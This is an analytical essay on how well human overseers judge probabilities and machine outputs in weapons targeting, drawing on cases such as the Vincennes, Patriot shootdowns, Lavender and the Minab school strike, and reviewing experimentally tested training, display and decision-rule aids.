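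Because of this gap, an analyst could follow the procedure correctly and call the brigade's launch "low" if every vehicle in the farming district were far from any building. Yet the munitions would mark about ten harmless vehicles, most of them with a driver. The procedure would also leave out farm workers walking along the track. The brigade would need a second estimate, which multiplies the expected number of false marks by the number of people in and around each vehicle.

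One part of the procedure would suit an autonomous weapon. For a moving target, the analyst may draw the circles around civilian objects along its route instead of around the target. A strike inside any of these circles would count as "high". The brigade's staff could draw circles around all the farmhouses in the district and program the munition not to attack inside them. That would protect people in the houses, but not the tractor drivers in the fields.

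### Whether the estimates are accurate

The Joint Staff said in its briefing that "never before has a nation taken such measures and resources" to reduce civilian casualties. Gregory McNeal, a law professor, reported in 2011 that, by official figures, fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned American strikes that followed the procedure had caused collateral damage.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found far more harm when they visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq for The New York Times Magazine in 2017. By their count, one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, while the coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. Their sites were all in a few areas near Mosul, so the rate may not hold for the whole campaign, and McNeal's figure covers other strikes. But these differences are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. The military had mostly judged from the air,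 while Khan and Gopal could question survivors.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of predicted and actual casualties. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure how well an estimation tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics were practical and necessary because predictions and outcomes differ. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said his team had used old census figures. He also said American forces had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in Afghanistan in 2015.

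No one therefore knows how well calibrated the estimates are. When analysts predict five casualties, the true average might be two or twelve. Like the officials in Friedman's surveys, the analysts have never had their judgments scored. An army could check the estimates by sending investigators to a random sample of strike sites, or by interviewing residents by telephone where fighting makes visits too dangerous.

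### How often mistaken identity is the cause

Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. In a third, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they believed the convoy was about to attack.

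Other counts give different shares. In McNeal's figures, failed identification accounted for 70 percent of the cases in which planned strikes caused collateral damage, malfunctions for 22 percent, and a deliberate decision to accept the harm for 8 percent. Khan later found that the military, in its own reports on Iraq and Syria, cited misidentification in 4 percent of civilian casualty cases. At the sites she visited, misidentification was a factor in 17 percent of cases and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The counts cover different wars and kinds of attack, and a mistake about who was in a building is easy to miss if nobody visits it.

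By CNA's figure, even a perfect collateral damage estimate would address only about half the harm. A commander can understand the estimate and weigh it conscientiously but still kill the wrong people if the description of the target is wrong.

More time to look does not necessarily correct that description. On 29 August 2021, six American drones followed a white Toyota through Kabul for eight hours. Analysts feared that the containers in the car held explosives for Islamic State, but they held water, and the driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lewis said on Twitter that the strike fitted a typical pattern of misidentification and of civilians moving into the area (Defense Daily, 2021). In some earlier drone strikes he had studied, an operator or analyst knew that civilians were present, but the information never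 reached the commander.

An American general was missing a similar fact when he approved a strike on two snipers in a building in Mosul in March 2017. He did not know that civilians were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. An American aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb, which set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known about the civilians. The general believed the building was almost empty, and nothing in this account suggests that he weighed harm against gain badly given that belief.

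CNA argues from such cases that a human decision at the moment of firing offers limited protection. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more of its effort to protect civilians into planning, for example by studying normal civilian activity in an area before an operation. Civilian casualties fell, and the missions appeared no less effective. The brigade could do the same by learning which vehicles use the tracks at harvest time. Such planning is one of the better-supported remedies in the operational record, although other changes during those years may have contributed to the fall in casualties.

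### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the navy's most advanced combat system. Aegis recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

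Aegis had recorded the right facts but had not identified the aircraft to the crew as an airliner, so it is slightly too simple to say, as writers often do, that the crew overrode a machine's correct identification. According to the navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, one operator briefly saw a military code, probably from another aircraft back at the airport. After he reported it, his colleagues seemed to fit new information to the idea of an attack, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

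The display made the mistake easier to make because it showed the altitude as a number on a small screen, separate from the main picture. Operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended showing the altitude on the large display.

Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats. Someone said that the aircraft might be commercial, but most of what he heard suggested a fighter. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack. Iranian F-14s used the same airport, but airliners used it every day, so a single glimpse of a military code was weak evidence. Nobody in the control room had the job of asking how many flights from that airport were airliners.

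Fourteen months earlier, the captain of another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. A rule that made captains slower to fire would have saved the airliner, but it could also have led to more attacks like the one on the Stark.

### The Patriot batteries

Patriot, an American air-defence system that can classify radar tracks and fire by itself, comes closest to an autonomous weapon in these cases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. According to CNA, friendly fire of all kinds accounted for 17 percent of American casualties in the main phase of combat.

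The software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Britain's inquiry found that the criteria for this classification, which covered many such missiles from around the world, were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The weapon's crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were the missile's target. They also lacked some of their communications equipment, which might have given them a wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

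The operators understood the warning that a missile was coming, but they appear not to have known how often the software would give that warning by mistake in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in view of some 60 Patriot batteries. With that many flights, even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen eventually.

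Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the campaign, and there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for each one. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have given about as many false warnings as correct ones. A crew might still have found that false-alarm rate, about 0.02 percent, reassuring.

Two of the eleven Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. By the break-even rule, that record was worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as stopping a missile was good. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise rate. A missile with a chemical warhead, which the coalition feared, could have killed many people.

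The second shootdown involved a different misunderstanding. After the Tornado was shot down, the batteries kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer had apparently meant only to prepare for a decision, but had in effect given the order to fire. Knowing that the software was 99.98 percent accurate would not have helped, because the officer needed to know what the system would do once the launchers were ready.

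Every battery ran similar software. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wrote that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem years earlier. Those findings had not led to changes in the software or in what crews learned.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system helped select people as targets in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of it based on the testimony of six intelligence officers. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers had often approved a target in about 20 seconds, mainly by checking that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that the officers were often a "rubber stamp" for a system that erred as much as 10 percent of the time.

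According to +972, the 10 percent came from a manual check of several hundred marked people, so unlike the brigade's detection rate, it is an estimate of the share of marks that were wrong. If that share held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 of them were not militants by the army's own definition. Checking for a man's voice or name would have corrected very few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men too.

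On this account, the officers knew the error rate and went ahead anyway, so better statistical training would not have changed much. How they weighed civilian lives mattered more. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. At the known error rate, a hundred strikes on junior targets would have hit about ten wrongly marked men, while the rules would have permitted 1,500 to 2,000 deaths among the people around the targets. Those figures are limits, not a count of the dead, but with limits that high, even a perfectly accurate Lavender could have left most of the danger to civilians in place.

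The Israeli army disputes the account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Records of how long these examinations took and how often analysts rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute, but the army has not published them.

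Later reporting focused less on the software and more on the army's rules. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. It also reported that the army often estimated the number of people in a building from mobile phone use across the wider neighbourhood. An officer who received only the resulting number could not have known how crude the estimate was.

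### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, an air strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing mostly children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The best available account of why an Iranian primary school was hit comes from officials who spoke to the American press, as relayed by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

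AI played a part in the targeting but did not create the original error. Keating notes that the strike was one of 1,000 on the first day, in a barrage that Maven helped to coordinate. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Pentagon investigators blamed poor intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

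The staff thus seem to have relied on a check that the software was not performing. This is a kind of automation bias, but knowing an error rate would not have corrected it, because the staff needed to know whether the system compared the target list with recent images at all. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation.

An older safeguard could also have caught the mistake. Under the 2015 instruction, an analyst who has no image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the additional risk. Schools were on the list of objects that American forces should not strike without special justification. But a no-strike list protects a school only if someone has entered it as a school, and a collateral damage estimate for a supposed military compound would not include pupils. It is unknown whether the 90-day rule is still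 in the classified version, or whether anyone warned the commander about the age of the images.

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, it began an investigation in March and interviewed service members, but delayed a separate intelligence review. Members of Congress asked for the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't establish what the person saw or how long they had to look at it.

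### The Chinese ship

A few weeks into the same war, a false intelligence report circulated through the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the intelligence was false. One source said the incident had "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. They did not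 explain exactly how the analyst had used the chatbot or how anyone found the error.

Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, but the public facts would also fit an analyst who misread a correct answer or asked a careless question. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to report the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

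The commanders who planned the boarding received a finished report and had no obvious way to tell that it used a chatbot's output. A statistician would have had the same difficulty. The remedy is to label which parts of the report came from a chatbot and name who checked them against the original intelligence. The brigade commander should want the same information about the estimate of three launchers.

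### What the cases cannot show

Investigators study disasters but rarely study launches that went well, and nobody knows how many times an officer looked at a doubtful target and correctly held fire. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, and his decision became famous only because so much was at stake. The case of the Chinese ship would also have remained unknown if four people had not spoken to reporters.

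Without a record of the successes, we cannot calculate how often overseers make mistakes, or whether those with statistical training make fewer. The cases can show that a certain failure is possible and how it happened. Two Patriot shootdowns in 41,000 sorties comes close to being a rate, because friendly forces notice when an aircraft does not return. One school among 1,000 targets cannot be treated as a rate, because other strikes on the first day of the Iran war may have hit the wrong place without attracting an investigation.

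The causes are also disputed, often by people with something to lose. Fogarty stressed the strain on the crew of the Vincennes in his report. David Carlson, who commanded another American ship nearby, blamed the captain's aggressiveness. Central Command's staff and Palantir disagree about what Maven was supposed to do. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look much clearer than it was at the time.

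Most of these weapons were not autonomous. People chose the car in Kabul, approved Lavender's targets and planned the attack on Minab. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control over such decisions. An autonomous weapon would remove some sources of error, such as the misread altitude on the Vincennes, but also the last chance for a person to notice signs that a target is civilian, such as a football pitch.

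Armies could make the record much more useful with little extra work. Before each proposed launch, the staff would write down the probability that the target was real and the expected number of civilian casualties, and they would keep this record even if the commander refused. Investigators would then examine a random sample of the launches, including those that seemed to go well.

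## Training, displays and decision rules that have been tested

An army that started keeping such records now would need years of launches to learn how well its overseers judge. Meanwhile, it can use aids that researchers have tested. Most of the trials used students or online volunteers, and hardly any involved a decision that could kill someone. Nearly all the aids are meant to help people understand probabilities or know when to trust a machine, and very few would help a commander weigh civilian deaths against military gain.

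### Rewriting percentages as counts

The easiest aid to provide is a better-worded briefing. Suppose the staff tell the brigade commander that 2 percent of the vehicles in the farming district are launchers, and that the software marks 95 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles. To find out what share of the marked vehicles are launchers, the commander has to multiply 2 percent by 95 percent, multiply 98 percent by 5 percent, and divide the first product by the sum of the two.

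If the staff gave the same briefing in natural frequencies, they would tell the commander that 4 of the 200 vehicles are launchers, and that the software will mark about 4 launchers and about 10 other vehicles. The commander then only has to see that 4 of the 14 marked vehicles are launchers, which is 29 percent (the exact figure is 28). The staff can show their doubt about the base rate in the same way, as 2 out of 12 if the district has two launchers or 8 out of 18 if it has eight.

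Counts don't help when each group has its own total of 100. "95 out of 100 launchers and 5 out of 100 other vehicles" doesn't show the reader that there are 49 other vehicles for every launcher. The brigade's weapons specialists reported their trial results in this form.

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems of this kind without training them. The students reasoned correctly on 16 percent of the problems when the figures were in the usual percentages and 46 percent when they were in counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later gave doctors a cancer-screening problem. One of the 24 doctors who saw percentages found the answer, compared with 16 of the 24 who saw counts.

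Other researchers have found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, tried to reconcile twenty years of such experiments. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4 percent of people solved the problems with percentages and 24 percent with counts, so about three quarters still failed when given counts.

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) studied why people get these problems wrong even when the numbers are given as counts. Many participants converted the counts back into percentages and then got stuck, probably because school had taught them to treat percentages as the proper way to do probability. In another experiment, with 342 college students, counts helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

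These failures matter less if the commander's staff finish the calculation and report, for instance, that "of the 14 vehicles the weapon marks, about 4 will be launchers". The benefit also can't fade as a lesson does, because it depends on the briefing rather than the commander's memory. No one appears to have tested this format on officers using a weapons problem, though the experiment would take one afternoon at a staff college.

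### Short courses in probability

A commander with only a manufacturer's brochure has to convert its percentages into counts unaided, which people can learn to do. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer published a test of a computer tutorial that took less than two hours. One version taught students Bayes's theorem, the formula for calculating the answer from percentages, and the other taught them to turn the percentages into counts first. The students who learned to use counts improved more right after the tutorial and kept more of what they had learned when tested up to about three months later.

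Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* reports a similar difference in forgetting. Each of 113 students learned to solve a mammogram problem using one of four methods: the theorem, a two-by-two table, a grid of small figures, or a tree that splits a number of people into smaller and smaller groups. All four groups did equally well on new problems at the end of the lesson, but four weeks later those taught the theorem solved fewer than the others.

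A larger German experiment compared four short courses, with 515 students of law and medicine. All four helped, but the most successful one taught students to use a "double tree". For the brigade, the top half of a double tree would split the 200 vehicles into launchers and others, then split each group into marked and unmarked. The bottom half would regroup the same vehicles by mark, so the reader finds the 14 marked vehicles in one box and the 4 launchers among them in the box above. This course also worked about equally well for students weak in mathematics and those strong in it, which is a good reason to prefer it for officers whose schooling varies.

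All of these tests used written problems that contained every number the student needed. In a real launch, the briefing may omit the false-mark rate for the district. A course can teach an officer to notice the omission and ask for the rate, but none of these tests measured whether students would do so.

Training in forecasting addresses a different task, the analyst's estimate of how many launchers are hidden in the district. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a lesson that took less than an hour. It taught volunteers, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to review their mistakes. Over four years, volunteers who took the lesson had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those who did not. The questions ran for months after the lesson,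 so this is much better evidence of a lasting effect than there is for Friedman's two-minute text.

The effect is still modest. If Friedman's officials improved by 10 percent, their average score would go from 0.280 to 0.252, about what they would get by answering 50 percent to every question. The tournament volunteers also enjoyed forecasting and could revise their estimates as news came in. An analyst who has two hours and can't revise the estimate may benefit less from the same training.

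### Learning caution from a cautious program

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became better calibrated just by seeing a program's probabilities. The 300 participants, American adults from an online panel, looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

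The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 and saw a program's answer instead. They knew the program was right about 94 percent of the time.
3. They judged 180 more with no program and no feedback. Better answers raised their chance of a four-dollar bonus.

The researchers showed the program's answers to three groups of 100 people, using a different format for each group. The first group saw the program's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it on people's probability judgments. The second group saw probabilities corrected to match the program's accuracy, so more than four-fifths of them were either at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. The third group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

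Calibration improved only in the group that saw the overcautious probabilities. According to the average curve that the researchers fitted to this group's answers, cells that participants rated at 90 percent were blast cells about 68 percent of the time in the first phase and 77 percent in the last. The other two groups remained about as overconfident as before. All three groups got three or four percentage points better at telling the cells apart, and the group that saw the overcautious probabilities gained no more than the others.

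The first group had therefore become less certain about everything without learning which cells to doubt. Friedman's text had much the same effect, and both approaches would harm a staff that is already too cautious.

The experiment is also a reason for armies not to expect too much from feedback alone. Participants saw 100 correct answers in the first phase, but two of the three groups were no better calibrated afterwards. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which this kind of feedback also failed. Weather forecasters get far more feedback, over years, and perhaps good calibration requires that much.

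Judging a picture is close to what an operator does when the munition's software marks a vehicle under some trees. But participants knew that half of the cells were blast cells, and mistakes had very little consequence for them. They were also tested in the same session as the training, so the benefit may not last a week.

An army could use a deliberately cautious display in a simulator if it told the trainees. The researchers oppose secretly misleading people about how certain a program is. For real operations, the army would still want scores that match how often the software is right. The researchers also cite work in which people's confidence drifted towards that of the program they were using. An operator who spent months with the Air Force's overconfident targeting program might therefore become too sure, even about targets the program had never been shown.

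### Identification aids that show their own reliability

For decades, soldiers have had devices that help them tell friend from enemy. One kind, mounted on the rifle, sends a signal to whoever is in front of it, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies, identifying the soldier as a friend. If there is no reply, the device shows "unknown", and the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken.

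The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on the mix of enemies and friends in the area. Suppose one friendly transponder in five fails and there are no civilians. Among 50 enemies and 50 friends, the device shows "unknown" for all 50 enemies and 10 of the friends, so 83 percent of the unknowns are enemies. Among 20 enemies and 80 friends, it shows "unknown" for 20 enemies and 16 friends, so only 56 percent are enemies, even though the device works equally well in both places.

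Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable such a device is. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation. The device's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately when the reliability changed. Participants' trust in the device predicted how much they relied on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not.

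A verbal briefing can give only one reliability figure for the whole mission. Heather Neyedli and colleagues (2011) therefore put the reliability on the display, where it could change from moment to moment. They drew it as a pie chart or a patch of random mesh, either next to the identification signal or as part of it. Participants adjusted their reliance better when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability. This is consistent with the Vincennes incident, in which operators had to look away from the main picture to read the altitude.

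The task closest to real combat in this research used live ammunition. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired rifles at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through more or less light. Their identification aid was right either every time or 60 percent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability clearly affected the results. Twelve soldiers are too few for a precise estimate, but the experiment confirms that an aid's reliability matters when soldiers fire live ammunition with poor vision.

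Operators do not necessarily learn how reliable a system is by using it. In another American experiment, researchers randomly gave 22 operators of unmanned aircraft either a very reliable or an unreliable target identification system in a training simulator. The two groups trusted their systems about equally. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result supports telling operators how reliable the system is instead of hoping that they will learn it through use.

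Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a weapon that selects its own targets. The brigade commander would also need a different figure from the soldier with the rifle, namely the share of the munition's target identifications that will be correct in this district. That figure would have to be recalculated whenever the base rate or the weather changes.

### Drawing uncertainty on the screen

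Some displays show uncertainty in the icon itself. In 2002 Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz asked people to decide whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were friendly or hostile. Some participants saw icons that became more blurred as the identification became less certain, some saw sharp icons with numerical probabilities, and some saw blurred icons with numerical probabilities. Those who saw only the blurred icons did at least as well as the others, and better on some measures. An operator with dozens of contacts and no time to read numbers may need only a quick impression of how uncertain each identification is.

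Showing people how uncertain their data are does not necessarily make them hold their fire. Maria Riveiro and colleagues (2014) tested experts on a military target identification task, with and without graphics that showed the uncertainty in the sensor data. With the graphics, the experts needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, and they were no slower and reported no more workload. But they also labelled more objects as suspect or hostile. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when they are unsure and safety is at stake.

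That may be a sensible habit for someone defending a ship, but the law requires the opposite of an attacker, who must presume that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian. If the brigade gave its operator a display that showed uncertainty, it would also have to train the operator to apply that presumption, and then test whether the number of wrongful attacks fell.

Displays can also show a range of possible outcomes. Gardony et al. recommend counts over percentages, especially for people who are less comfortable with numbers. They also think well of hypothetical outcome plots, short animations in which each frame shows one possible result. In other researchers' experiments, these gave people a better sense of a spread of outcomes than error bars did. For the brigade, such an animation could run through twenty simulated launches, with the munition hitting a tractor in some, a launcher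 in others, and nothing in the rest. A commander who had watched it would find it harder to remember the launch only as "95 percent accurate".

### Agreeing on what "likely" means

Staff officers will go on describing probabilities in words rather than numbers, so some agencies define the words. American and British intelligence both publish lists that give each term a range of probabilities. Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the lists in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) and found that the two countries defined every term differently.

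| Term | American range | British range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | above 90% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% |

Neither agency had based its list on research into how people read the words. Ho and colleagues did such research and built a list from it. They asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, fitted each term. They then averaged the ratings and set the border between two terms at the probability where the second began to fit better than the first.

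Then they checked all three lists against the judgments of 27 British analysts. The analysts' own reading of a term fell inside its range on the new list 79 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the American list and 56 percent for the British one. The new list probably did better partly because its ranges are generally wider than the British ones and have no gaps, so a reading is more likely to fall in the right one.

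An official list of definitions may not help even when readers can see it. Ho and colleagues also analysed how members of the public in Britain and Australia understood sentences from a United Nations climate report. These readers could see the report's table of definitions, but only about a quarter of their interpretations agreed with it. They took "very likely", which the table defined as above 90 percent, to cover much lower probabilities.

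The study measured understanding and did not test decisions. Even a term that everyone reads the same way is too vague for a launch decision. On the American list, "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent. By the break-even rule, a commander with a 55 percent chance of success could accept a mistake at most 1.2 times as bad as a success is good. At 80 percent, the mistake could be up to four times as bad. Ho and colleagues recommend giving the word and the numbers together, which adds no work for the staff.

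### When explanations and dashboards increase misplaced trust

Showing people more of how a machine works often makes them trust it more without making them better at judging it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from a program that was about as accurate as they were, sometimes with an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of the decisions they made with the program's help.

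Showing people more detail about a model can make its mistakes harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, which may be because they had too much to look at.

The label on a system also affects how readily people follow its advice. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 people search for targets with help from an imperfect aid, which they presented as either an expert or a novice, with varying levels of confidence. People followed the advice most readily when the aid was an "expert" with high confidence. Relying on the label and the score is sensible if somebody has checked them, but a manufacturer could make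 them up, which would make relying on them dangerous.

Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a program that was sometimes wrong. People followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking the program's route much quicker than finding one themselves. By the same logic, a box around a vehicle labelled "launcher, 90 percent" gives the munition's operator nothing to check. A display that puts the picture beside photographs of a launcher and a local grain lorry lets the operator compare them. Adding the date of the most recent image of the site lets the operator see whether the information is old. Staff at Central Command might have questioned the Minab target if they had seen such a date.

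Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that make people think before they see a program's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked them less, so an army that chooses displays based on operators' preferences may choose the wrong one.

Measures to keep operators alert matter most when a system is reliable. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that a machine can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People who only monitor a display pay less attention and slowly lose the skill to take over, while a machine that fails occasionally keeps them alert. Exercises that plant wrong advice to test operators could also help keep them alert, without making the weapon itself less reliable.

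### A three-question rule for checkpoints

With a decision rule, the person doesn't deal with probabilities at all. The best military example is a short decision tree that Niklas Keller and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos (2016) designed for soldiers in Afghanistan who have seconds to decide whether the driver of a vehicle approaching their checkpoint or convoy is a suicide attacker.

NATO gave its soldiers five steps for responding to an approaching vehicle, from shouting to destroying it, but little guidance on when to go from one to the next. Keller and Katsikopoulos reviewed 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009 and found that soldiers used one cue, whether the vehicle slowed down or stopped. They nearly always escalated if it did not, and always ceased if it did. In 1,053 of the incidents the people in the vehicle were harmless, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The other seven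 were suicide attacks that succeeded.

The proposed tree asks up to three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as harmless.
2. If there is only a driver, does the vehicle obey signals? If not, treat it as hostile.
3. If it obeys, is there another sign of danger, such as a match with an intelligence warning? If so, treat it as hostile, and otherwise as harmless.

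The first question builds on a 2008 article by R. Bagwell in *The Army Lawyer*, which suggested that having several people in a vehicle is a sign that they are civilians. All the experts Keller and Katsikopoulos interviewed agreed. Keller and Katsikopoulos explain that suicide attackers are valuable to insurgents, so putting several in one car would waste them. Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree before they had the reports, so the reports were a fair test of it. The table covers the 1,053 harmless vehicles.

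| Vehicle | Number | Hostile according to the tree | Civilians whom soldiers hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| Driver only, did not obey | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| Driver only, obeyed, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| Driver only, obeyed, another sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60 percent. Nobody has used the tree in the field, and the estimate rests on one assumption that understates the reduction and another that overstates it. The first counts every driver the tree classifies as hostile as a casualty, although soldiers who faced the 74 drivers that did not obey hurt only 10 people. The second counts no casualties among the vehicles classified as harmless, although Keller and Katsikopoulos would still let soldiers fire warning shots at those vehicles, and incidents that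 went no further than warning shots hurt 33 people. A large reduction seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

Even if the tree had caught all seven attackers, only 7 of its 85 alarms, or 8 percent, would have been right. Shooting to kill at every alarm would be worthwhile only if the harm of hurting an innocent driver were less than one eleventh of the benefit of stopping an attacker. The designers therefore connect the tree to NATO's list of steps, so that an alarm leads first to a warning shot or a shot at the tyres. The brigade's munition has no such intermediate steps.

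With only seven attacks on record and almost no detail about them, a statistician could not have estimated how likely a given vehicle was to be hostile. When data are this scarce, simple rules are almost as accurate as statistical models. Katsikopoulos and his colleagues compared short decision trees with standard statistical models on 30 data sets. With many examples to learn from, the best statistical model was right 82 percent of the time and the trees 78 percent. With few examples, the figures were 76 and 75 percent.

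### A rule that British officers learned in two hours

The checkpoint tree had not been used in practice, so there was no evidence of whether officers would learn and apply one. Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*, tested this in the British Army. They first gave six instructors from the Infantry Battle School 32 versions of a mission in which a platoon has to secure a road junction for a convoy. For each version, the instructors rated four options: attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside firepower.

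The versions differed in fourteen respects, such as visibility. Three of these were enough to predict about 80 percent of the instructors' decisions: whether the platoon had a good approach, how strong the enemy was, and whether civilians were present. Banks and colleagues turned these three factors into a rule.

They then randomly divided 58 officer cadets and junior officers, none with operational experience, into two groups. One group learned the rule in about two hours, and the other used the army's standard method of step-by-step analysis, which both groups had already studied. Each person judged three missions at the start and three afterwards, from memory. The two groups' answers were about equally close to the instructors' average, but those who used the rule found the decisions less mentally demanding.

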